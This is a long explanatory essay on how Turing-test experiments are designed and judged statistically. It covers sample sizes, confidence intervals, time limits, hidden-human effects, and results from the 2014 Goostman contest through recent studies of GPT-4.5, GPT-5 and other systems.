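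A machine that was switched off could pass mostly because of the score sheet Warwick and Shah used. They presented this as a quirk of Turing's test, and used it to mock the idea that a pass implies human-level intelligence. But a judge who has to say which of two partners is human can easily choose between one who is chatting and one who is silent.

### What thirty games can show

Turing's forecast concerned the chance that an average judge would identify the machine, which means the rate over a very large number of games. Even if one accepts the 30% mark and the organisers' way of counting, 30 games give only an estimate of that rate, just as 30 tosses give only an estimate of how often a bent coin lands heads.

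Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 experiments out of 100. For ten out of 30, Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives an interval of about 19% to 51%. The result is compatible with a program that fools one judge in five or one that fools half of them. Counting only the six judges who actually marked Goostman as human, the interval is about 10% to 37%.

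Another way to see the problem is to imagine a program whose true rate is exactly 30%, so that it never really exceeds the mark. The chance that it fools exactly *k* judges out of 30 is

C(30, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(30 − *k*),

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* judges from 30. Adding up these chances from *k* = 10 to *k* = 30 gives 41%. Such a program would score at least as well as Goostman in about two contests out of five. Even a program with a true rate of 25% would do so about one time in five.

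Goostman would have had to fool 14 of the 30 judges to make luck an unlikely explanation. A program that fools judges 30% of the time has less than a one-in-20 chance of doing that well. A program that fools exactly one judge in three would need about 510 games to meet the same standard, because its rate is only about three percentage points above the pass mark.

The organisers did well to give Goostman a different judge in each of its 30 games, because one gullible person could affect only one verdict. If three judges had played ten games each, the score would have been even less certain.

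### Five programs and several contests

Goostman also had the best score of five programs, and the best score in a group is likely to be partly luck. The organisers would presumably have announced a pass for any program that crossed 30%, so the relevant chance is that at least one of the five would. The table gives this chance if all five have the same true rate.

| True rate | Chance that one program fools 10 or more judges of 30 | Chance that at least one of five does |
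|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 27% |
| 25% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 93% |

The first row is fairly realistic, since 20% was the average for the five programs in 2014. A standard chi-squared test suggests that five equally good programs would produce scores at least as uneven as theirs about 8% of the time. The calculation is only approximate because the same 30 judges questioned every program. Goostman was probably better than Cleverbot, but the evidence that the programs differed at all is weaker than most researchers would accept, and the evidence that Goostman was better than Elbot, which fooled eight judges, is negligible.

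Repeating a contest has a similar effect. A program that fools judges at a true rate of 30% and enters three contests with 30 judges each has an 80% chance of fooling ten or more judges in at least one of them. For a program with a true rate of 25%, the chance is 48%. If organisers hold a contest every few years and announce a historic first when a score reaches the pass mark, the announcement will tend to come in a year when chance raised the score.

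The evidence for the steady improvement that the organisers reported is no stronger. Goostman probably convinced seven of 24 judges in 2012, and it convinced ten of 30 in 2014, a gain of four percentage points with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Pooling the two contests gives 17 out of 54, or 31%, with an interval of about 21% to 45%. The pooled figure ignores any changes the makers had made to the program, but it is arguably a better estimate of Goostman's ability than the 2014 score alone. It doesn't settle whether the true rate was above or below 30%.

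### Proving that there is no difference

If the pass mark is 30%, a machine passes by exceeding it, and an ordinary significance test can show that it has. A 50% mark is harder to test because the claim is that judges cannot tell the machine from a human. To support that claim, an experimenter has to show that there is no difference. Failing to find one is not enough, because a small or careless experiment can easily miss a real difference.

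If 30 judges had guessed between two verdicts, a result at least as far from 15 as Goostman's ten would occur about 10% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, so ten out of 30 is "not significantly different" from 50%, even though the judges identified the program two times out of three. An organiser who treated this as proof of indistinguishability could have announced a pass at a 50% mark as well. A test that looks only for scores below 50% gives 4.9%, which is just significant, but a conclusion that depends on the choice of test is weak.

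If judges are bored and click at random, every machine will also reach the 50% guessing rate, however bad it is. The same may happen if the hidden partner gives them no evidence to judge by. The 2023 experiment's report gives the example of a partner that never speaks.

Experimenters can guard against this by including a weak comparison system that attentive judges should catch. ELIZA is the usual choice, and it also provides a measure of the *ELIZA effect*, people's tendency to credit simple programs with understanding. Before collecting any data, Jones and Bergen specified in their 2024 plan that GPT-4 would pass only if ELIZA scored significantly below 50% and GPT-4 did not. ELIZA scored 22%, so the judges were not clicking at random, and the experiment was large enough to detect a bad imitation.

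The 2014 contest had no designated comparison system, but Cleverbot served as one by accident. Judges identified it as a machine in 28 of 30 games, which suggests that they were paying attention. This counts in the organisers' favour, but it doesn't strengthen the case that Goostman was indistinguishable from a human.

A weak comparison system can show that judges spot a crude program, but not that they would notice a small difference. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, with an interval of 44% to 63%, so their true rate of identifying it as a machine might be as high as 56%, which is better than chance. Jones and Bergen acknowledged that a critic could always ask for a tougher comparison.

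*Equivalence testing* is more direct. The experimenter decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies within that margin. *BEAGLE* (2026) applied the method to a program that simulates students' work. Seventy-one people made 852 judgements about whether a piece of work was real, and were right 52.8% of the time. The analysis used *d′*, which measures how well people can tell two things apart and is zero when they can't do it at all. The margin was 0.3 in either direction. The measured value was 0.15, and two tests, one for each end of the range, ruled out values beyond the margin.

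The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of margin. A judge with a *d′* of 0.3 and no leaning towards either answer would be right about 56% of the time, so anyone who considers 56% a meaningful advantage should reject the conclusion. The 852 judgements also came from only 71 people, about 12 each, so they carry less information than single judgements from 852 people would. Still, the stated margin lets readers see what "no difference" means and dispute it.

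A machine can avoid the difficulty by scoring significantly *above* 50%. Jones and Bergen tested for this in 2025, although they knew of nobody who had proposed it as a requirement. GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike character, won 74 of 107 games judged by undergraduates and 111 of 147 judged by people recruited online. The combined 95% interval is about 67% to 78%, which is too high to be explained by guessing. Another model, LLaMa-3.1, won 49 of 108 games judged by undergraduates. That is not significantly below 50%, but its interval extends from 36% to 55%, so the result is much weaker evidence that those judges could not tell the difference.

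### How many games a test needs

The number of games determines how precise any of these results can be. For a true rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the number required for 95% confidence is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

A margin of ten percentage points either way requires about 96 games when the rate is near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. Halving the margin to five points quadruples the number of games to about 384. With 30 games, the margin is about 18 points. The Royal Society event had 150 games in all, enough to measure one program to within about eight points, but the organisers divided them among five programs.

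Turing's own benchmark requires the most games because the experimenter has to measure two error rates and compare them. If both are near 50%, estimating the difference to within ten percentage points takes about 192 games with the machine and another 192 with men pretending to be women.

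## How long the interview must last

More games make a result more precise, but they can't make up for games too short to expose a weak program. In 2014 each judge had five minutes to question two partners, which left an average of two and a half minutes for Goostman.

### Six messages in five minutes

In the ten games whose transcripts Warwick and Shah published, the judges sent Goostman 58 messages, between four and nine per game, with an average of about six. They sent the hidden humans 46.

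Only about half of the 58 messages asked Goostman anything. The rest were greetings, remarks and answers to its questions. One judge asked it nothing. That judge greeted it, apologised for a typing mistake, mentioned working in a curry stall, told it to relax and named Edinburgh as home, then marked it "unsure". Turing's sample examination on the sonnet asks four questions about a single line of verse, so a judge with six messages could fit in one such line of questioning.

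The time limit also disadvantaged the humans more than the program. Goostman answered all 58 messages and never took longer than 22 seconds. The hidden humans had to think and type, and in eight of the ten games they left the judge's last message unanswered. Time ran out just after one judge asked a woman her age and another asked a woman which smell she really hated, and both judges marked the women as machines.

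Goostman did best in these ten games, and the judges in the other 20 may have asked more questions. Warwick and Shah accepted that longer games would make a stronger test, but they kept to five minutes because Turing used that figure in his forecast.

### What more time can expose

A program that relies on prepared lines will eventually repeat itself. In all ten published games Goostman asked where the judge was from, and in seven it asked about the judge's work, often in exactly the same words. Anyone who reads the transcripts together can easily see that the lines were prepared, but each judge saw only one transcript, and Goostman never repeated a sentence within a game.

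Kurzweil saw Goostman repeat itself when he sent ten messages to a version of the program in June 2014. After the third, it replied that he still hadn't told it where he lived. He said in the fourth that he lived in the capital of the United States, but the program repeated its reply word for word after the seventh and made the same complaint again after the ninth. At the Royal Society, eight of the ten judges whom Goostman fooled or left unsure had sent it six messages or fewer. Kurzweil's chat is only one conversation, possibly with a different version, but it suggests that many of those judges stopped just before the repetition would have started.

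The same chat shows how little the program understood. When Kurzweil mentioned the capital of the country that built the Great Wall, Goostman replied, "Tell me more about Capital. I like to learn about different places!" One of the 2014 judges, who marked Goostman as human, had told it, "I live in a prison of abstractions", and received the same reply with "Prison" in place of "Capital".

Longer interviews also give a program more chances to contradict itself. Goostman told one judge that it was 13. When another judge guessed that it was "quite a mature person", it said this was possibly right, and the judge recorded it as an adult. Neither judge could notice the conflict because the two answers came in different games. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of answers, since *n* answers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six answers form 15 pairs, and 18 form 153.

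A simple calculation shows how much length might matter. Suppose each message has a chance *q* of drawing a reply that gives the machine away, and that these chances are independent. The machine then survives *n* messages with probability

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each message has a 10% chance of exposing the machine, it survives six messages 53% of the time but 18 messages only 15% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the figures are 94% and 83%. In real conversations the chance isn't constant, because a suspicious judge asks harder questions. Still, tripling the length should reduce a poor imitation's chance of surviving much more than a good one's.

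### Ned Block's stored conversations

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of prepared lines. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that would fit into a test of fixed length, such as an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one, and sends the next line. After each later message, it repeats this with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

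Block's machine would answer every question sensibly and could refer back to earlier remarks, because the programmers had allowed for them. Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how replies are produced, not only on whether they are sensible.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. If a judge has *k* sensible things to say at each turn, covering *n* turns takes

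*k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*n*

stored replies. With only 1,000 possibilities at each turn, which is surely too few, six turns take about 10¹⁸ replies. Twenty-seven turns take about 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block didn't think this rescued the definition he was attacking, because a definition of intelligence has to give the right answer for imaginary machines too.

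But Turing offered his game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition, so the size of the machine matters. Shieber, the Harvard computer scientist who objected to the 2014 pass mark, argued in 2007 that a sufficiently long conversation rules out Block's explanation for any machine of feasible size. This seems right, because each extra question multiplies the number of conversations the programmers would have had to foresee, so a machine that keeps answering well must be working out at least some of its replies.

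Practical chatbots avoid having to store a reply for every possible conversation by treating many different messages alike and ignoring most of what came before. This is why Goostman could ask Kurzweil where he lived after Kurzweil had already told it. A five-minute interview may be too long for a complete table of conversations, but it is still short enough for this simpler method.

### Two hours or a lifetime

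Kurzweil had thought about the length of the test long before 2014. He and Mitch Kapor spent months negotiating the rules of their 2002 bet for $20,000. Kapor doubted that a machine could understand the subtler human experiences and emotions well enough to imitate a person convincingly.

Their rules require three judges and four candidates: the computer and three hidden humans. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. The humans must try to respond as humanly as possible. No candidate has to tell the truth, and any of them may invent a life story.

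Kurzweil wins if a computer meets two conditions before the end of 2029. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three hidden humans.

In the bet, a judge has two hours with a single candidate, 24 times the length of a whole game at the Royal Society. The ten judges in the published transcripts each sent about ten messages in five minutes, counting both partners. At that pace, a judge in the bet could send a candidate about 250 messages. The judge could return to a topic an hour later, or teach the candidate a game and see whether it remembered the rules.

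The rules are much weaker on the number of judges. A program that fools 30% of judges would persuade at least two out of three about 22% of the time. The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but three verdicts are still very few, even if the judges reach them carefully.

Kurzweil's complaint about the 2014 event was consistent with these rules. He thought five-minute interviews made it very likely that a program would fool naive judges. In an earlier book he had predicted a period of premature claims, which "knowledgeable observers, probably including myself" would debunk.

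Harnad asked for much more than two hours, writing for the University of Southampton that a machine must be indistinguishable from a person "for a lifetime, if need be". He regarded the test as a research programme in which scientists should try to build a system that can do everything a person can do, and so explain how the mind works. Checking whether people can tell the system from a person is only the last step. A program that gets through five minutes without general ability contributes nothing to this research, whatever percentage of judges it fools.

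This is a good reason not to confuse a score with an explanation of the mind. But a lifetime is useless as a rule for running a test, because there would be no result until the judge died. It also wouldn't answer Block's objection, because a lifetime of conversation is still finite. The useful part of Harnad's demand is the phrase "if need be", which would let the judge decide when there has been enough conversation, instead of setting a time limit.

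### A test with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues ran such a test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They recruited 210 people for 84 games, half of them between a computer and a human and half between a man and a woman. They excluded two games because of server problems at OpenAI and eight because participants had misunderstood their roles. This left 37 games of each type and 185 people, each of whom took part only once.

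The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each contestant, and the human contestants sat in another. Before the game, everyone practised with a dummy chatbot for as long as they liked, and the judges rehearsed typing to two partners at once and recording a decision. During the game, a player had to wait for a reply before sending another message. After deciding, the judge stopped typing and put a sticky note on each laptop, one marked "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN", then moved a chess piece in front of a camera to summon the experimenter, who photographed the notes. In the other games, the notes were marked "Man" and "Woman".

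The computer was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, and judges identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games (97%). In the man-imitates-woman games, they were right in 16 of 37 (43%). One sentence in the paper's results section swaps these two scores, but the abstract and statistical tables match the order given here.

The machine very clearly failed by Turing's comparison, because it fooled the judge in only one game while the men did so in 21. The men's success rate of 57% is not significantly different from the 50% that guessing would give, so the judges may have been unable to tell who was who. The machine would have failed whether it was compared with the men's rate or with chance.

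The games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, and the games in which a man imitated a woman lasted about 24. A five-minute limit would have cut short all but four of the 74 games, and in those four the judge was right. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short limits may explain why language models passed earlier tests.

Their own data do not establish this. They fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the odds of a correct decision depend on other quantities:

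logit(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × game type + β₂ × duration.

Game type had a large effect, but duration had no significant one. Judges who took longer were not reliably more or less accurate.

Length may still matter, because the judges chose when to stop. An easy game could end after six minutes and a puzzling one after 30. Longer games may have given the judges more evidence but also been harder to decide, and these two effects would tend to cancel out. The games with the computer could add little evidence about length, because the judges made only one mistake in them. To learn what a five-minute limit does, an experimenter would have to limit some judges to five minutes at random and let the others continue.

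Temtsin and colleagues recommend setting aside at least 44 minutes for each game, which would have been long enough for 97% of theirs. They added two standard deviations to the average length of the man-imitates-woman games to get this figure. Experimenters who run only the games with a computer could plan for 23 minutes, which would have been enough for 90% of those games. They intend these figures for booking rooms and don't want anyone to use them to cut a judge off. They point out that under any fixed limit, a program can use up the time with long replies and so face fewer questions.

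At 44 minutes a game, measuring one machine's win rate to within ten percentage points would take 96 games, or 70 hours. Turing's comparison would take 384 games, or 282 hours. Temtsin and colleagues could manage with 37 games of each kind because the difference they found was very large.

### Fifteen minutes with newer models

OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo in November 2023, so it was an old model by the time Temtsin and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026. They think their result may hold for other language models too because, in their view, progress has become incremental, but an experiment by Jones and Bergen is evidence against this.

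Jones and Bergen had found that GPT-4.5 won most of its games under a five-minute limit. To see whether judges would do better with more time, they recruited 205 people online and ran 396 three-party games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, along with LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

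If each system played about a third of the games, the 95% interval is about 51% to 67% for GPT-5 and about 48% to 64% for LLaMa-3.1. GPT-5 probably did a little better than the people it played against, while LLaMa-3.1 might have done slightly better or slightly worse. The judges rejected ELIZA five times out of six, so they weren't careless.

LLaMa-3.1 is the best guide to the effect of length because it took part in both the five-minute and the 15-minute games. Its overall win rate was 56% in each, but the judges differed. Those in the longer games were all recruited online, while those in the five-minute games also included undergraduates, who picked LLaMa-3.1 as the human in only 45% of games. The online judges must therefore have picked it in roughly 65% of their five-minute games. The fairer comparison is between that figure and the 56% in the longer games. The fall is small enough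 to be chance, but it is also what one would expect if extra time helped the judges a little.

Extra time may help judges less against a large language model than it did against Goostman, because the model composes each reply afresh and receives the conversation so far along with the latest message. Within a 15-minute chat, it does not run out of replies or lose earlier details such as where the judge lives. Its replies can still reveal that it is a machine, but the two weaknesses that Kurzweil found in Goostman within ten messages have largely gone.

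The two experiments look contradictory only if length is the main difference between them.

| | Temtsin and colleagues | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 |
| Instructions to the model | Play a student and answer in formal language | Play a humanlike character |
| Length of a game | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 15 minutes |
| Setting | University rooms | Online |
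| Judges | Members of one university | People recruited online |
| Machine's win rate | 3% | 59% and 56% |

The games were similar in length. About 59% of the games with GPT-4-Turbo had finished within 14 minutes. If a time limit had stopped the rest at that point and forced their judges to guess, the machine would have won seven or eight of the 37 games, or about 20%, which is far below 59%. So the absence of a time limit cannot account for most of the gap.

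The model probably accounts for much of the difference, since models of that generation also lost three-party games with short time limits. GPT-4o, a slightly later model related to GPT-4-Turbo, won 21% of its five-minute games against Jones and Bergen's judges, though it had no character to play. Temtsin and colleagues also describe a small experiment with seven-minute games in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times out of ten.

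The model's instructions may also have mattered. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors but also to "answer in formal language", in no more than two sentences. Dolan reports that Jones and Bergen's judges tended to think a partner was human when it answered directly and didn't sound too formal. The model was also pretending to be a student at the New Zealand judges' own campus, so they could ask it about the place. A stranger online would have had less local knowledge to test it with.

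The two results are therefore compatible. An older model with rather stiff instructions lost almost every game against judges who could take as long as they wanted, while newer models with better instructions competed successfully for 15 minutes. It is unknown how GPT-5 would do with Temtsin's judges and no time limit. Jones and Bergen's games also have no man-imitates-woman results for comparison. GPT-5's 59% is close to the 57% that the men achieved in New Zealand, but this proves little because the judges and setting were different.

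A fifteen-minute interview is a much better test than a five-minute one. But if the claim is that judges *cannot* tell a machine from a person, the judges should decide when the interview ends. Otherwise, the result shows only that they couldn't tell in the time allowed.

### One minute on video

Very short tests remain popular because they are easy to run. About 1.5 million people played the online game *Human or Not?*, chatting with hidden partners for two minutes at a time. Temtsin and colleagues report that the players identified the chatbots 60% of the time.

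Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes video avatars, has since shortened the interview to one minute. *Griffin*, which it published on 1 October 2026, introduces a model that listens, speaks and moves on a live video call, and describes it as the first to pass the "real-time, video Turing test". The evidence is that 48% of the people who talked to it believed they had talked to a real person.

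According to Sina's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026), Tavus recruited participants through an independent research platform and told them they would have a one-minute call with another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. Afterwards they answered several questions about their partner, and only the last one raised the possibility that the partner was not a real person. Of the 54 people who had spoken to Griffin, 26 thought it was human. Tavus tested its previous system the same way, and it fooled one person out of 41.

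That is a striking improvement, and sustaining a face and a voice in real time is in some ways harder than typing. But the 95% interval for 26 out of 54 is about 35% to 61%. Tavus had also told the participants that they were meeting a person, so unlike Turing's judges they had no reason to ask a searching question, and a minute of small talk on a set topic left little room for one. The result is better evidence about whether an unsuspecting caller will notice an avatar than about whether a judge could expose one.

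Most of the people who became suspicious did so within the first 20 seconds. This suggests they noticed something about how the avatar looked, sounded or reacted, since 20 seconds is hardly long enough for a contradiction to emerge. A longer call would test the conversation as well. The 48% would still be hard to interpret, because Tavus arranged no calls with real people for comparison.

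## The hidden humans and the side-by-side comparison

A machine's score means little without a human score to compare it with. Tavus had no human score to compare with its avatar's 48%. A three-party test provides one in every game, but the machine can then win either because it is convincing or because the human it is compared with is unconvincing.

### Why a two-party test is usually easier for the machine

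A judge with only one partner must compare it with a mental picture of how people chat, which may be out of date. With two partners, the judge can ask both the same question and compare their answers. The judge also knows that exactly one of them is a machine, so each has an even chance of being the machine before the conversation starts. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint, give both as reasons why the three-party test is probably harder.

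The judges in the 2024 experiment with GPT-4 did not know that three in four partners were machines. Jones and Bergen told them that their partner would be a human or an AI, then assigned them at random to GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. The judges called 48% of all partners human, roughly what one would expect if they assumed even odds. If they had known the real odds, they would presumably have been more suspicious and judged both GPT-4 and the real people human less often than the 54% and 67% recorded.

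A little algebra shows how the two formats are related. Suppose judges in a two-party test call a share *h* of people human and a share *m* of machines human. Now give a judge one of each. The judge forms an opinion of each partner separately, picks the one that seems human if the opinions differ, and tosses a coin if they agree. The machine's expected win rate is

*m*(1 − *h*) + ½[*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*)] = ½ + ½(*m* − *h*).

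The machine reaches 50% only if judges call it human as often as they call people human. If the judges are trusting, *m* and *h* both rise, and the effect tends to cancel out. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people 67%, which gives GPT-4 an expected win rate of about 43%. It therefore passes the 50% mark in the two-party test but narrowly misses it in the side-by-side comparison. ELIZA's 22% gives an expected win rate of about 28%, close to the 23% it later scored in real three-party games. A judge who compares the two partners instead of tossing a coin would probably catch the machine more often than these estimates imply.

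The two-party test can be harder to pass than the three-party test. If judges are so suspicious that they call only 30% of people human, a machine they call human 40% of the time fails a two-party test with a 50% pass mark but should win 55% of its three-party games.

Jones and Bergen chose the two-party format in 2024 because it is easier to run and has no third player whose manner could distort the result. The second advantage disappears once the experimenter compares the machine's score with a human one, since dull people will then lower the human score. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, considers both formats valid, each with its own methodological implications. A two-party test is also closer to everyday life, where a stranger's message arrives without a second one for comparison.

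The online game *Human or Not?* was a very large two-party test. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and 60% of games against bots, so they must have recognised people more often than they recognised bots. But the people were players themselves, with no duty to help, and some posed as bots for fun. A player who has met a few such people can no longer treat a robotic answer as good evidence of a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) says the game mainly measures how easily people can be deceived in a short time, which seems right.

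### The people behind the other screen in 2014

Warwick and Shah used the stricter format, so their figures can be used to compare Goostman with the hidden humans, which their claim did not do. In Goostman's 30 games, the judges marked the hidden human as human 23 times (77%), as a machine five times and as "unsure" twice. They marked Goostman as human six times (20%). That gap is far too large to call the two indistinguishable.

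The hidden humans might have scored higher still if the organisers had asked them to help the judge, as Turing wanted, and given them a reason to try. The request to stay anonymous may also have lowered their scores.

One of JFred's games shows the trouble this could cause. The judge asked the hidden human's name and got the answer "i dont kno". When the judge asked again nearly four minutes later, the person still didn't know. Warwick and Shah call the conversation "quite terse", but the person may have been following the instruction to stay anonymous. The judge marked the person as a machine, with 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation, and took JFred for a man, probably American. In another game, a hidden human asked the judge about getting caught in the rain that morning and gave her name as Patricia. That judge recognised her as human.

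Other hidden humans teased the judge. A teenage boy, asked whether he was a computer, replied "What do you think?" and later wrote "maybe who knows". Another person, asked about being a robot, answered "Maybe" and described their job as talking to the judge. Both judges still identified the person as human, but they also marked the program as human. Dodging questions was one of Goostman's main habits, and a judge can't use it as a clue if the hidden human does the same.

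Dull answers from the hidden humans helped the programs in another way, because some judges sent more messages to the more talkative partner. One judge sent Elbot six messages and the hidden man three. Another sent JFred seven and the hidden human four. Both judges then mistook the program for the human and the human for the program.

The *confederate effect*, a term Shah and a colleague used in 2005, occurs when a judge mistakes a hidden human for a machine. The two papers on the Royal Society event describe at least nine cases. In six of them, the judge also marked the program as human. Warwick and Shah wrote that they were "not so interested" in this mistake because their subject was the machine's success. Under Turing's rules, however, mistaking the person for the machine also means mistaking the machine for the person, so a program can win without doing anything clever if the person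 is unconvincing.

Judges probably mistake people for machines more often now that machines are better. When chatbots were poor, a coherent answer was enough to identify a person, but a judge who expects fluent machines may suspect anyone. In two sets of two-party games, roughly three in ten people failed to pass as human. Real people convinced 67% of the judges in the 2024 experiment, and *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports 71% for games in which students questioned either a fellow student or a machine.

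The judges' reasons suggest that evasiveness still makes a witness seem less human. One judge in 2024 was completely certain that a person was an AI, partly because the person "wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up". Other judges had fixed ideas about how people behave. One, who was also completely certain that a person was an AI, asked, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving".

### Whether a foreign child should face a foreign child

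Goostman's persona was a 13-year-old Ukrainian, but in the program's ten published games, Warwick and Shah describe only one of the hidden humans as a teenager and none as a non-native speaker. The others they describe include several adult women and a "senior" man who told the judge he was 26.

Judges therefore had to decide whether Goostman wrote like a foreign child without seeing how a foreign child writes. Four of the six judges who marked it as human recorded a non-native speaker, so that part of the imitation worked. A real Ukrainian schoolboy on the other side of the screen would have given them a comparison. He might have made as many mistakes in English, but he would probably have answered simple questions about his day, while Goostman asked again what the judge did for a living.

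Sociologists have worked this way for two decades. In their imitation games, an outsider tries to pass as a member of a group to which both the judge and the hidden human belong. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) review this research in *Cultural Competence in Context*. Even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the country's majority. In a game about rock climbing, a language model used the slang correctly and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who didn't climb might not have noticed anything wrong with its answers.

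However, matching may make the human opponent easier to beat, because a child with limited English has fewer ways to help the judge than an articulate adult does. The result also supports a narrower claim, that the program can pass as this sort of child. Turing didn't require matching, and it would be sensible to run both kinds of game. Matched games would test whether the character is a good imitation, and games against ordinary adults would test whether the program can compete with people who can express themselves freely.

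Segersven and Henttonen ran a test in May 2026, in Finnish and with no time limit. Each of the 36 participants acted as judge and hidden human at the same time. After each question, the judge saw the person's answer and ChatGPT 5.2's answer together, so typing speed could not be used to tell them apart. The software also gave the model the length of the person's answer and prompted it to write about as much, which removed the other difference that had favoured the talkative programs of 2014.

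In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, but it passed by the rule they had set beforehand. However, among the 33 judges who decided, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 35% to 67%, so the experiment can't rule out that judges are right two times out of three, as the 2014 judges were against Goostman. The matching was also incomplete, because the model played a Finn aged between 18 and 35, while the volunteers who signed up were 37 on average.

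Wellyanto and colleagues used the closest possible match, because the hidden human in their game was the same person the system imitated. They built the system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues then had to say which partner was real, and they chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not significantly better than guessing, but 20 rounds are too few to show that the imitation was good.

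### The 1,023 games of Jones and Bergen

Before 2025, language models had done badly when judges could compare them with a person. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Restrepo Echavarria (2025) ran ten three-party games, and the judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine. It lost partly because they thought it answered more intelligently than the human did. Restrepo Echavarria concluded that the model fails the test because its intellectual abilities surpass those of individual people. Giunti replied that such limited data do not fully justify concluding that it failed. With ten games, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so they probably did better than chance, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much better.

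Jones and Bergen then ran a far larger three-party test. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and 158 online workers through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The students' average age was 21, and the online workers' was 39. The two groups played separately, so each judge faced a hidden human from the same group.

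Everyone played eight games, four as the judge and four as the hidden human, in random order. In the judging games, each person met one machine from each of four categories:

- GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, a set of instructions describing the character it should play;
- LLaMa-3.1 with the same kind of prompt;
- one of those two models without a character;
- a weaker comparison system, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a character.

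When a category held two systems, the software chose between them at random. No judge could meet GPT-4.5 with its persona more than once, so 254 different judges played its 254 games. In that respect the design was as sound as the one at the Royal Society, and it used more than eight times as many judges.

The judge saw the two conversations side by side and wrote first in each. Players sent one message at a time, each up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge had to say which partner was human. Judges couldn't answer "unsure", but they could record how confident they were. Half the games had at least eight messages and lasted at least 4.2 minutes.

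Jones and Bergen publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They predicted that judges would do no better than chance against the two models with a persona, but would beat chance against ELIZA. The table shows how often each machine won.

| Machine | Against students | Against online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
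| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The remaining 264 games, with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 playing no character, bring the total to 1,023.

GPT-4.5's result is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can pass a five-minute test. Its judges knew that one partner was a machine, could compare it directly with a person, and still picked it as the human almost three times out of four. LLaMa-3.1's 56% is harder to summarise, because judges picked it as the human more often than the online workers but about as often as the students.

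Jones and Bergen explain how a machine can seem more human than a person. A judge compares each partner with ideas of how people and machines behave, rather than observing humanness directly. People differ in how well they fit those ideas, so if two people competed for the judge's vote, one would often seem more human than the other. GPT-4.5 was evidently better at seeming human than most of its opponents.

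The people competing against the model were at a disadvantage because they had no preparation, while the model used a persona that had already proved successful. Jones and Bergen had selected that persona after trying five prompts on seven language models. They acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

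The hidden humans also had no stake in the outcome, the same weakness as in 2014. They had to persuade the judge, but Jones and Bergen describe no reward for succeeding. They weren't completely careless, since they beat ELIZA in more than three games out of four. But a person can try hard enough to look more human than ELIZA and still look bored beside GPT-4.5. The experiment therefore shows that the model beats ordinary people making an ordinary effort, but not whether it would beat people with money at stake.

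### Why the students did better than the online workers

Across all the machines, the students correctly picked the person in 61% of games, and the online workers did so in 47%. Every machine, with or without a persona, did worse against the students. The difference was largest for LLaMa-3.1 without a persona and smallest for GPT-4.5 with one, where it could easily be due to chance.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could rely on common ground, since they attended the same university and could ask a partner about current slang or where to have lunch on campus. A real student could answer from experience. The models' prompts listed the current psychology classes, but that covers little of what a student learns by living there. Temtsin's judges in New Zealand also shared a campus with the hidden humans, and they were almost never wrong about the machine.

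The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. That probably isn't the main reason for their higher accuracy, because they did better than the online workers with every type of question but one. Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy consistently in both groups.

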